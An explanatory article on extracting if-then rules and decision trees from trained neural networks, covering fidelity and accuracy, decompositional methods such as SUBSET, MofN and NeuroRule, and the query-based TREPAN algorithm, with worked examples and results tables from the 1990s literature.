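# Extracting rules and decision trees from trained neural networks

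## What is rule and tree extraction?

Rule extraction is a branch of machine learning whose methods produce if-then rules from a trained neural network, meant to classify inputs as the network does. Tree extraction produces a decision tree instead. Any decision tree converts directly into rules, so researchers usually treat the two as one subject. The resulting rules or tree are called an extracted model. The first methods date from 1988. They are useful because a neural network often predicts well but stores its knowledge in a large set of numbers that nobody can read, whereas a doctor or a loan officer can check a short list of rules line by line.

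### Networks, trees and rules

A feedforward network consists of simple units in layers. The input layer holds the features of a case, the output layer holds the network's answer, and between them lie one or more layers of hidden units. Every connection between two units has a weight, which may be positive or negative. Each unit also has an activation, its current value. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, writes this total for unit *i* as

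net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + θ_i

where a_j is the activation of unit *j*, w_ij the weight from *j* to *i*, and θ_i the bias. A transfer function then squashes the total. A common choice is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−net)), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually by backpropagation, an algorithm that traces the error on labelled examples back through the layers and shifts each weight so as to reduce it.

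Suppose a lender uses a small network with no hidden units and three yes/no inputs, coded as 1 and 0: steady income, large existing debt, and home ownership. The weights are 5, −3 and 3, and the bias is −4. The lender approves a loan when the network's logistic output exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. For an applicant with a steady income, a large debt and a home, the total is 5 − 3 + 3 − 4 = 1 and the output is 0.73, so the lender approves the loan. Without the home, the total is −2 and the output is 0.12, so the lender refuses.

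A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests. The case starts at the top, the root, and each internal node applies a test, or split, that sends the case down one branch. At the bottom it arrives at a leaf, which holds a class. A path is the sequence of tests from the root to one leaf, and each path is a rule. A tree for the lender's network would test income first, then debt, then home ownership, and its four paths read:

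1. If the applicant has no steady income, refuse.
2. If the applicant has a steady income and no large debt, approve.
3. If the applicant has a steady income, a large debt and a home, approve.
4. If the applicant has a steady income, a large debt and no home, refuse.

Each condition in the "if" part of a rule is an antecedent. The rules agree with the network on all eight possible applicants. We can also merge the rules that end in the same class, as Al Iqbal (2011) does in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*. The merged rule is to approve an applicant who has a steady income and either no large debt or a home. If income were a sum of money, the tree would compare it with a threshold, say 30,000. A test of one feature against one threshold is an axis-aligned split.

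Craven gives several reasons why real networks are much harder to translate. Even in 1996, a typical network had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases. Hidden units let the effect of one feature depend on the values of others, so raising an applicant's income might help in one case and hurt in another. Individual hidden units also seldom correspond to a recognizable property of the applicant. Such a property may instead be represented by a pattern across many units, each of which is also part of many other patterns.

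Most tree extraction uses techniques from two algorithms that learn trees from labelled examples, CART (published in 1984) and C4.5 (1993). Both build the tree from the root down, and at each node they score every candidate test on the examples that reach it. C4.5 scores a test by information gain. If a share p_j of the examples belongs to class *j*, then −Σ p_j log₂ p_j is the number of bits needed to identify an example's class, and the gain is the drop in that number after the split, averaged over the branches. Take ten past applicants, five good and five bad, so that identifying the class takes exactly 1 bit. One test divides them into a group with four good and one bad and a group with one good and four bad, for a gain of 0.28. Another isolates four bad applicants and leaves five good and one bad, for a gain of 0.61, so C4.5 picks the second. By default, C4.5 uses a variant called the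 gain ratio, because plain gain favours features with many values. According to Duch's teaching notes *Understanding the data*, CART uses the Gini index, 1 − Σ p_j², and picks the test that leaves the least impurity, which here would also be the second.

This procedure is greedy because it chooses the best test at a node before trying any below it, and never revisits that choice. When the class depends on whether two features differ, neither feature may show any gain on its own, so a greedy algorithm can miss a tree that a person would find immediately. Each split also divides the examples among more nodes, so the lower tests are chosen using little data.

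### The task and the reasons for it

Craven defines the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Craven adds that the method should scale to networks with many inputs and units, and should need no special training procedure or architecture. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that tries to meet all of these requirements by submitting inputs to the network as queries and growing a tree from the labels it returns.

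One obvious motive for extraction is trust, since users of a medical diagnosis system want to know how it reaches its decisions before they rely on it. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, said that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Engineers of safety-critical systems need to check them, and Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, lists verification and hazard mitigation among the uses of extracted rules. Scientists may hope that rules will reveal a relationship that the network has picked up from the data but nobody had noticed. Craven also mentions transferring knowledge. People can edit rules, carry some over to a related task, translate them into a database query, or use them to correct a partly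 wrong set of expert rules.

A decision tree can also be learned directly from the original labels, without a network. Al Iqbal favours this over methods like TREPAN, which add a second round of learning in which the tree is trained on the network's predictions, including its mistakes. Craven replies that networks generalise better than the usual tree learners on some problems, so a tree that imitates the network might keep part of that advantage. This is reasonable, but where a directly trained tree predicts as well as the network, extraction has no benefit for someone who only wants good predictions in readable form. A directly trained tree is therefore the natural baseline for any extraction method, although it cannot help someone who has to understand a particular network already in use.

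### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted model gives the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the correct label. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes f_R for the function that the rules compute, f_N for the network's function and h for the true one, and defines

fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

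over a test set. Suppose a lender tests a network and an extracted tree on 100 past applicants whose outcomes it knows.

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agrees with network | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| Tree disagrees with network | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The network's accuracy is 90% and the tree's fidelity is 92%. With only two classes, the tree is right whenever the network is wrong and the tree disagrees with it, so the tree's accuracy is (88 + 6) / 100, or 94%, which is higher than the network's. If all eight disagreements had been on applicants that the network classified correctly, fidelity would still be 92%, but the tree's accuracy would drop to 82%.

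Zhou concludes from this that when the network makes an error, the extracted rules must either copy it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Perfect fidelity would lower the accuracy of the tree in the table from 94% to 90%. Zhou attributes the difficulty to confusing two goals. Rule extraction *using* networks treats the network as a tool for getting accurate, readable rules, so fidelity doesn't matter. Rule extraction *for* networks tries to find out how a given network works. An extracted model that outperforms the network is then defective, because it misdescribes the network. Someone auditing a deployed credit model has the second goal and so learns little from a report of high accuracy alone.

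A tree's fidelity depends on the test inputs, because a tree can match the network on ordinary applicants but not on unusual ones. It also depends on how lopsided the network's answers are. If the network approves 95 of 100 applicants, a tree with a single leaf that approves everyone has 95% fidelity but doesn't explain how the network decides.

### The first attempts

Zhou traces the field to Stephen Gallant's connectionist expert systems of 1988, which used a neural network in place of a hand-written knowledge base. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes the medical version, in which units stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments, and each could be true, false or unknown. To explain why a unit was true, Gallant's procedure listed the inputs that contributed to that result, sorted them by weight, and added them to a rule one at a time until the weights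 in the rule exceeded those left out, so the remaining inputs could not overturn the conclusion. Doctors judged the resulting rules "reasonable", which is encouraging but does not measure their quality. Baron also reports that the method could produce a great many rules, not all of them pertinent, and that Gallant saw it as an aid to the engineers who build expert systems.

Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, also working on medical diagnosis in 1988, searched for rules by trying combinations of conditions on the whole network. Each yes/no feature can appear in a rule as a positive condition, as a negative one or not at all, so *n* features allow 3^n rules. That is 27 rules for the three-feature loan example, but about 3.5 billion for twenty symptoms. To keep the search manageable, Saito and Nakano capped the number of positive and negative conditions in a rule and considered only combinations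 that occurred in the training data. Craven points out that the cap can make rules too general. If the network requires one symptom to be present and three others to be absent, a search that stops at two negative conditions may accept a rule that leaves out one of the three.

### The 1995 taxonomy

By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews and colleagues to propose classifying them by five criteria, and later surveys have largely kept to this scheme.

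| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Expressive power | The form of the rules: plain if-then rules, M-of-n rules (which fire when at least *m* of *n* conditions hold), or fuzzy rules with graded conditions such as "income is high" |
| Translucency | How much of the network's interior the method uses |
| Portability | Whether the method works on any network or needs a particular architecture or training procedure |
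| Rule quality | Accuracy, fidelity, consistency (rules from different training runs classify alike) and comprehensibility |
| Complexity | The computation that the method requires |

This scheme measures comprehensibility by counting rules and antecedents. The count is easy to make, but it reflects only the size of the rule set. Finding out whether people can follow the rules requires experiments with readers.

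Methods are now classified mainly by translucency, which is how much they use the network's internals. A decompositional method builds rules from the network's weights or hidden activations, typically one unit at a time, and then combines them. Craven illustrates this with a network whose output is on if any of three hidden units is on. The first hidden unit is on when features 1 and 2 are both true, the second when features 2, 3 and 4 are, and the third when feature 5 is. Substituting these conditions for the hidden units gives three rules from inputs to output. This substitution works only if each hidden unit behaves roughly like a switch. A pedagogical method uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs, so it applies to any model that can be queried. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. They use some internal information, such as which weights are large, but their rules lead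 directly from inputs to outputs.

The borders between these classes are not firm. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, class Gallant's 1988 system as decompositional, while Al Iqbal classes it as pedagogical because it tests combinations of input values against the network. Al Iqbal's own algorithm learns a small tree for every unit and then substitutes one into another. Al Iqbal calls it eclectic, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues class very similar methods as decompositional. The originators of the taxonomy later added a fourth class, compositional, in *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998), mainly for methods that extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which process sequences. Craven's terms can also confuse readers of the older literature. Craven uses "global" for methods that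 relate inputs directly to outputs and "local" for those that work unit by unit, whereas in current usage a global explanation covers the network's behaviour as a whole and a local one covers a single decision.

### The size and shape of the literature

El Mekkaoui and colleagues searched the major databases without limiting the year and included 89 papers describing 81 distinct methods. Of these methods, 78 explain the whole network and only 3 explain individual decisions. The true total is larger because the review excluded fuzzy rules, recurrent networks and papers that only apply an existing method. Many papers appeared in the 1990s. Publication then slowed, perhaps because interest in neural networks had declined, and picked up again in recent years as interest in interpretability returned.

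Craven and Shavlik (1999) complained in *Rule Extraction* that, despite almost a decade of active research, the technology had made less of an impact than it should have. The methods also fell behind as networks grew deeper. Of the fourteen algorithms that Hailesilassie tabulated in 2016, only one was designed for deep networks. In 2023, El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most methods still addressed networks with no more than three hidden layers.

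## How are rules read from the weights of a shallow network?

The decompositional methods of the early 1990s mostly treat a unit as either on or off. A logistic unit can take any activation between 0 and 1, but its activation is close to 1 when its total input is well above zero and close to 0 when the total is well below. If every unit's activation is always near 0 or 1, each hidden or output unit is in effect a Boolean rule, and extraction means finding the conditions that make the rule true. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, consider this assumption mild because a small change to the logistic function makes it steeper and pushes activations towards 0 or 1.

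The assumption also simplifies the arithmetic. A link contributes its full weight when the unit it comes from is on, and nothing when that unit is off. A unit therefore turns on when the weights of its active links add up to more than a threshold, which is the negative of its bias. Because activations are never negative, a link with a positive weight can only push the unit on, and one with a negative weight can only push it off. A rule for when the unit is on therefore needs only plain conditions for the positive links and negated conditions for the negative ones. Each link is either in the rule or not, so *n* links allow 2^n candidate rules (about a million for twenty links) instead of 3^n.

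### Searching for subsets of links

Craven gives the example of a unit with five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The threshold is 9. A subset search, in the form that Towell and Shavlik describe, begins with sets of positive links that exceed the threshold. The links from x1 and x2 add up to 10, as do those from x1 and x3, and all three together make 14, but x2 and x3 only reach 8. For each successful set, the search then looks for negative links that could cancel the surplus. The two pairs have a surplus of 1, which x5 would wipe out, so their rules must require x5 to be off. The set of three has a surplus of 5, which x5 cannot cancel. The result is three rules:

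1. If x1 and x2 are on and x5 is off, the unit is on.
2. If x1 and x3 are on and x5 is off, the unit is on.
3. If x1, x2 and x3 are on, the unit is on.

*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced KT, an algorithm of this family, and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. KT also finds disconfirming rules, which give the conditions under which a conclusion is false.

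Every additional link doubles the number of subsets to search. A unit with links from 228 inputs, the number in one of Towell and Shavlik's networks, would have about 4 × 10^68 subsets. Testing the heaviest links first saves some effort. In Craven's example, once x1 alone fails to switch the unit on, no other single input can. The search still grows exponentially, so Fu limited the number of conditions in a rule, as Saito and Nakano had. With twenty links, a limit of four conditions would leave 6,196 subsets.

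A limit that works for one problem may be too low for another. For one of their DNA problems, Towell and Shavlik estimated that the lowest safe limit could require considering more than 100,000 subsets. A limit also doesn't guarantee a readable result. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik's version, SUBSET, restricts the number of rules per unit instead.

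Long lists of this kind can also hide a simple pattern. Towell and Shavlik show a unit with links of equal positive weight from B, C and D, and a link from E with a negative weight of the same size. The subset search returns four rules for this unit, which reduce to one M-of-n rule: the unit is on if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} hold. Craven's unit also has a shorter description, namely x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}. Towell and Shavlik noticed that such patterns were common in the output of SUBSET and designed the MofN algorithm to look for them directly.

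### Networks built from existing rules

MofN was meant for networks of a particular kind, which start out as a set of rules. An algorithm called KBANN builds them. Suppose an expert supplies four rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong:

- A holds if B and C hold.
- B holds if H does not.
- B holds if G holds and F does not.
- C holds if I and J hold.

KBANN creates a unit for each condition and each conclusion. Two rules lead to B, so KBANN also adds two intermediate units, one per rule, and B activates when either of them does. KBANN gives large weights to the links that correspond to the rules and sets each bias so that the unit behaves like its rule. For example, unit C could have a weight of 4 from each of I and J and a threshold of 6, so that it activates only when both are on. KBANN then adds weak links elsewhere, which let training bring in features that the expert left out.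 Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation then adjusts it to fit labelled examples, and MofN converts the trained network back into rules.

This starting point helps extraction because the weights begin in tidy groups and the hidden units have names. A rule extracted from unit C can be labelled "C", as long as training has not changed what the unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik found that units' meanings were usually quite stable in the trained networks they examined.

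### The six steps of MofN

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik) gives the example of a unit Z with seven incoming links and a threshold of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights between 6.0 and 6.2, and those from B, D, E and G have weights between 1.0 and 1.2.

1. Cluster the links. The algorithm puts each link in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest, until no two clusters lie within 0.25 of each other. Z ends up with one cluster of three links and one of four.
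2. Average the weights. Every link takes the mean weight of its cluster, which is 6.1 for the three heavy links and 1.1 for the four light ones.
3. Eliminate clusters that make no difference. The light links can add at most 4.4. With one heavy link on, the total is then at most 10.5, which is too little, and with two heavy links on it is already 12.2. The light links never decide the outcome, so the algorithm removes them. Where this calculation settles nothing, it runs through the training examples and drops any cluster that none of them needs.
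4. Re-optimise the biases. The earlier steps can shift the point at which a unit comes on, so the algorithm freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, using a steeper logistic function. Z needs no correction.
5. Extract a rule with weights. For Z, the rule is that 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F must exceed 10.9.
6. Simplify. Two true conditions are enough and one is not, so the final rule is "if 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z".

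For yes/no inputs, this rule reproduces the original unit exactly, because any two heavy links supply at least 12.0, while one heavy link and all the light ones supply at most 10.6. Treating the links in a cluster as interchangeable reduces the number of cases to check. Seven separate links have 128 subsets, but counting how many links are on in each of the two clusters leaves 20 cases.

Simplification is harder when several clusters remain. One of Towell and Shavlik's examples has four conditions with weight 5.1, three with weight 3.5 and a threshold of 10. Expressing this without numerical weights takes three rules, which require either two conditions from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. If a unit would need more than five such rules, MofN keeps the weights. Towell and Shavlik say MofN's running time grows roughly as the cube of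 the number of links per unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially.

### Tests on DNA sequences

The 1993 experiments used two problems from molecular biology for which both labelled examples and approximate rules existed. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein binds to start the expression of a gene. The data contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. Rules from the biological literature required such close matches that they recognised none of the promoters, so they classified only 50% of the sequences correctly. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps and the DNA it discards when making a protein. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 examples at random from 3,190, and 21 textbook rules classified 61% correctly.

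They ran tenfold cross-validation ten times on each problem. Each run divided the examples into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other nine. Besides SUBSET, they compared MofN with three methods that don't use a network. C4.5 learned from the examples alone, LINUS gave C4.5 the conclusions of the expert rules as extra features, and EITHER edited the expert rules directly. The figures for EITHER came from its developer's thesis and covered only the promoter problem.

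On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those of all four other methods and statistically indistinguishable from the networks. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and only SUBSET was clearly worse. Training a network first and then extracting rules from it therefore improved accuracy on one of the two problems. Towell and Shavlik suggest that promoters suit M-of-n rules because the protein can bind at several sites, and it matters only that enough of the bonds form. They acknowledge that sequence problems in general may favour the method.

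SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents on promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents on splice junctions. A MofN rule set for promoters, extracted after training on all the examples, has only nine rules, but five of them still contain numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky". The rules do bring out one biological finding, which is that the trained network had stopped using the expert rules' conditions on the twist of the DNA helix. EITHER dropped the same conditions, which suggests that the cause was the data rather than the extraction method.

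Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, though only on training examples.

| Rules | Overall agreement | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSET, splice junctions | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| MofN, splice junctions | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| SUBSET, promoters | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| MofN, promoters | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

These numbers contain small inconsistencies. The accompanying text gives 87% instead of 86% for SUBSET on splice junctions, and an average of 0.98 and 0.10 cannot be 99%. Neither affects the main pattern. The rules agree closely with the network where it is right and mostly disagree with it where it is wrong. The promoter problem has only two classes, so an agreement of 0.10 means that the rules gave the correct answer in about nine out of ten cases that the network got wrong. The networks made few errors on their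 training data, so this figure is probably based on a small number of cases. Even so, someone reading the rules to find the network's mistakes would have missed most of them.

Towell and Shavlik argue that the rules can outperform the networks because extraction removes overfitting, the fitting of accidental patterns in the training data. Many weak links can add up to a wrong answer, and MofN deletes most of them. As evidence, they report that the rules outperformed the networks on promoters in earlier tests, but that the advantage disappeared after they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting.

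Towell and Shavlik found further evidence in the MONK's problems, two artificial tasks defined on the same 432 examples. In the second task, a case belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 plain if-then rules with six antecedents each, whereas an M-of-n rule only has to require at least two of the conditions but not three. Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules and measured how many training examples it took to classify all 432 cases correctly. For all but one of the kinds of damage from which the networks could recover, the MofN rules needed fewer examples than the network. But with seven of the fifteen damaged rule sets for the second task, the network could not learn even its training data, and extraction then rarely found the right rule.

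### NeuroRule

Another way to get short rules is to shrink the network before reading it. In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) start from an ordinary network with one hidden layer and no expert rules. They add a penalty to the training error to drive small weights towards zero and keep the others from growing large. They then prune the network, make the hidden activations discrete, and compose rules from the result.

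The pruning test uses the product of two weights, *w* from an input to a hidden unit and *v* from that hidden unit to an output. The method removes the input-to-hidden link if |vw| ≤ 4η₂ for every output, where η₂ is a small constant. The factor of 4 comes from the slopes of the transfer functions, which are at most 1 for the hyperbolic tangent in the hidden units and at most 1/4 for the logistic function in the output units. Deleting a link from a yes/no input therefore changes the output by at most |vw| / 4, which is no more than η₂. If the output was within η₁ of its target, and η₁ + η₂ is less than 0.5, the classification cannot change. This guarantee covers only one deletion at a time, and the method may delete many links in a round, so it retrains the network afterwards and stops when accuracy falls below a chosen level, 90% in these experiments.

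Lu and colleagues illustrate the procedure on 1,000 artificial customer records with nine attributes. A customer belongs to Group A if one of three conditions holds:

- The customer is under 40 and has a salary between 50,000 and 100,000.
- The customer is between 40 and 59 and has a salary between 75,000 and 125,000.
- The customer is 60 or over and has a salary between 25,000 and 75,000.

Pruning reduced the network from more than 350 links to 17, and from four hidden units to three. The pruned network had an accuracy of 96.3% on the training records.

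The next step replaces the strict on-or-off assumption with a looser one. Lu and colleagues group similar activations of each hidden unit and substitute the average of the group, after checking that the network's accuracy survives. The three units ended up with 3, 2 and 3 possible values, which makes only 18 combinations. Running each combination through the output layer showed that five of them led to Group A, and three rules about the hidden units covered those five. A second set of rules described how the inputs produce each hidden value. Substituting the second set into the first, and discarding a rule that required a customer to be both under 40 and over 60, left four rules for Group A:

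1. Salary under 100,000, no commission, age under 40.
2. Salary of at least 25,000, some commission, age 60 or over.
3. Salary under 125,000, no commission, age 40 to 59.
4. Salary between 50,000 and 100,000, age under 40.

The original definition does not mention commission. But customers in these data receive a commission only if their salary is below 75,000, so the network could use commission in place of that salary boundary. With this substitution, the four rules are equivalent to the definition. A reader can also see from the rules, but not from an accuracy score, that the network would make errors if the link between salary and commission changed.

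C4.5 produced 18 rules from the same records, eight of them for Group A, with thresholds such as a salary of 45,910. This comparison favours NeuroRule because Lu and colleagues had divided salary into bands of 25,000 and age into bands of ten years before training, so every boundary in the true definition was already an input to the network. C4.5 had to estimate them from the raw numbers. Across eight such artificial problems, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on test data in three, less accurate in four and equal in one. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) make the more modest claim that extracted rules are comparable to decision-tree rules in accuracy, number and length.

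Sometimes a hidden unit keeps too many inputs even after pruning. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) trains a new, smaller network with one output for each of the unit's discrete values. This network is pruned too, and the process repeats until every hidden unit has few inputs. Lu and colleagues needed this step for a genetic problem with 60 attributes, but not for most of the other problems they had solved.

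### Where the assumptions fail

Hidden units in ordinary networks often take intermediate values. Suppose that A and C in the seven-link example are themselves hidden units, each with an activation of 0.7, and that F is off. Under the 2-of-3 rule, A and C count as on, so Z should be on. But together they supply only 8.5, which is below the threshold of 10.9. If the four light links are also on, the total rises to 12.9 and Z comes on, so the result depends on links that MofN removed as irrelevant.

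Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, met this problem when they added hidden units that no expert rule had defined. The new units were less likely to settle near 0 or 1, and the researchers sometimes had to steepen their logistic functions gradually during training. Output units can also violate the assumption that activations are near 0 or 1, because a network with many classes usually picks the class with the highest output, even if that output is far from 1.

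MofN also relies on weights that fall into clusters, which standard training does not encourage. Towell and Shavlik therefore restricted the method to networks built by KBANN. Craven later tried it on ordinary networks, adding a penalty during training that draws weights together. On promoters, the rules reached 88.9% accuracy against 92.1% for the networks, and their fidelity on test examples was 89.3%. On NETtalk, a text-to-speech problem, accuracy was 83.0% against 87.0%, and fidelity was 91.5%. The rules were still more accurate than those of C4.5 on both problems. Surprisingly, the penalty made little difference. Without it, the promoter results were essentially the same, and the NETtalk rules were just as accurate but had about 108 more antecedents. The size of the rules was a more serious problem. On NETtalk, an average of 17.5 rules contained more than 600 antecedents, or about 35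 per rule.

Methods that describe each unit separately also depend on each unit having a recognisable meaning. KBANN names its units in advance, but Towell and Shavlik found that training can change a unit's meaning considerably when the expert rules lack a concept the task requires. An ordinary network often spreads a property across many hidden units, so a rule for one unit may not correspond to anything a reader would recognise. Craven adds that the number of rules tends to rise with the number of units, even if the larger network has learned nothing more complicated.

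NeuroRule avoids some of these difficulties by pruning and retraining the network before extracting rules. The rules describe this changed network, whose outputs may differ from the original's, so they are a poor guide to a model already in use.

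## How is a tree grown by querying the network?

TREPAN ("trees parroting networks") is a pedagogical method, so it makes no assumptions about weights or hidden units. Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network serves as an oracle, meaning that it supplies the labels. TREPAN first replaces the training examples' original labels with the network's outputs. It then grows a tree from the root down, much as C4.5 does, except that it can create more inputs and label them with the network.

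The extra inputs make up for the shortage of data deep in a tree. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets describes 303 heart patients, of whom about 273 are available for training in each round of tenfold cross-validation. If every split divides the patients evenly, a node four levels below the root receives about 17 of them. If the two classes are equally common at that node, the estimate of their shares has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so chance has a large influence on the choice of split. In the 1995 experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. It would therefore add 983 queries at this node, which reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. TREPAN can use invented patients because the network supplies their labels. A tree trained directly on the data can't use them, because nobody knows whether an invented patient has heart disease.

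### Drawing the queries

A query is useful at a node only if it would reach that node, so TREPAN treats the tests along the path to the node as constraints. It uses the training data to estimate a separate distribution for each feature. For a discrete feature, it counts how often each value occurs. For a continuous feature, it centres a narrow bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves. It then draws each feature's value independently, subject to the constraints. If the only constraint is an income above 30,000, TREPAN draws the income from the part of its distribution above 30,000 and the other features from their full distributions.

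M-of-n tests on the path complicate this, because an input can satisfy them in several ways. In Craven's example, x1 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and x2 is equally likely to be true or false. The path requires that x1 is above 0.4 and that either x1 is below 0.6 or x2 is true, or both. Given that x1 is above 0.4, the last two conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. TREPAN picks one of them at random, with odds of 2 to 3, enforces it, and draws the remaining values freely. This distorts the sample somewhat, so that both conditions hold in 40% of the inputs instead of the 25% that exact sampling would give. TREPAN also never uses a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path, since finding an input that satisfies all the tests could then become a hard search problem.

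### Choosing the next node

Most tree learners finish one branch before starting another. TREPAN instead expands the leaf that offers the greatest possible gain in fidelity, which it measures as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node *n*, and fidelity(n) is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach node A, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach node B, where it agrees only 55% of the time. The scores are 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 for A and 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.045 for B, so TREPAN expands B first, even though four times as many inputs reach A.

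A node's score is the share of all inputs that reach the node and get a different class there than the network gives them. This is an upper limit on the gain from expanding the node, and the next split may achieve much less. Expanding the highest-scoring node first also produces a series of trees, each with one more internal node than the last, so a user can choose a size.

### Building an m-of-n split

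TREPAN takes its method of forming splits from ID2-of-3, a tree learner that Murphy and Pazzani published in 1991. It begins with the best single-feature test and tries to improve it by adding conditions. An added condition can make the test easier to pass, as when 2-of-{a, b} becomes 2-of-{a, b, c}, or harder, as when it becomes 3-of-{a, b, c}. TREPAN keeps the change that improves the score most and repeats this until no change helps.

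Suppose a network outputs "yes" when at least two of three independent conditions a, b and c hold, each with probability 1/2. Testing a alone has an information gain of 0.19 bits. Both 1-of-{a, b} and 2-of-{a, b} raise the gain to 0.31 bits. One more step from either test leads to 2-of-{a, b, c}, which separates the classes perfectly, with a gain of 1 bit. A tree restricted to single-feature tests would need five internal nodes to represent the same function.

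This procedure, called hill climbing, can stop before it finds the best available test if no single change improves the current one. The version in Craven's thesis keeps the best two candidates at each step instead of one. It also rejects additions that do not significantly change how the test divides the cases, and afterwards deletes any condition whose removal does not reduce information gain.

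### When to stop

A node becomes a leaf when the network almost certainly gives nearly all inputs there the same class. If p_c is the share of inputs in the most common class, the condition is

Prob(p_c < 1 − ε) < δ

and Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05. As long as every case at the node has the same class, Craven's thesis gives the number of cases needed as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. This comes to 52 cases. If the network gives even one of them a different class, the node remains open to expansion.

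The other stopping rule is a limit on the number of internal nodes, which was 15 in the 1995 experiments and 31 in most of the thesis experiments. In the thesis, TREPAN also holds back some training examples and returns whichever tree in the series has the highest fidelity on them.

### Results on four datasets

The networks in the 1995 experiments learned to predict heart disease, recognize promoters (468 sequences this time), recognize protein-coding regions in 20,000 stretches of DNA, and identify the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes. To make the voting problem harder, Craven and Shavlik removed the most informative vote, which was on freezing physicians' fees. Each network had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. The table gives percentages on test data.

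| Measure | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6 | 83.5 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 95.9 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the directly trained trees on all four problems, and the difference was significant on all but promoters. Craven explains in his thesis that he chose problems on which networks outperform ordinary tree learners, because extraction makes most sense there. The results therefore do not show how common such problems are.

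Because all four problems have two classes, these figures also determine what share of the network's errors each tree repeats. On promoters, the network is wrong in 9.4% of cases. The tree disagrees with it in 14.3% of cases and is 3.0 points less accurate, so the tree must be right and the network wrong in about 5.7% of all cases. The tree therefore repeats 40% of the network's errors. The same calculation gives 58% for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. The heart disease tree could therefore be much more useful than the promoter tree for finding the network's mistakes.

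The trees also look small when measured by internal nodes. On protein coding, TREPAN needed 10, compared with 155 for C4.5. But a node with an m-of-n split contains several conditions, so Craven and Shavlik also counted symbols, one for each condition.

| Size of tree | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN nodes | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| TREPAN symbols | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |
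| C4.5 nodes | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| C4.5 symbols | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| ID2-of-3 nodes | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| ID2-of-3 symbols | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |

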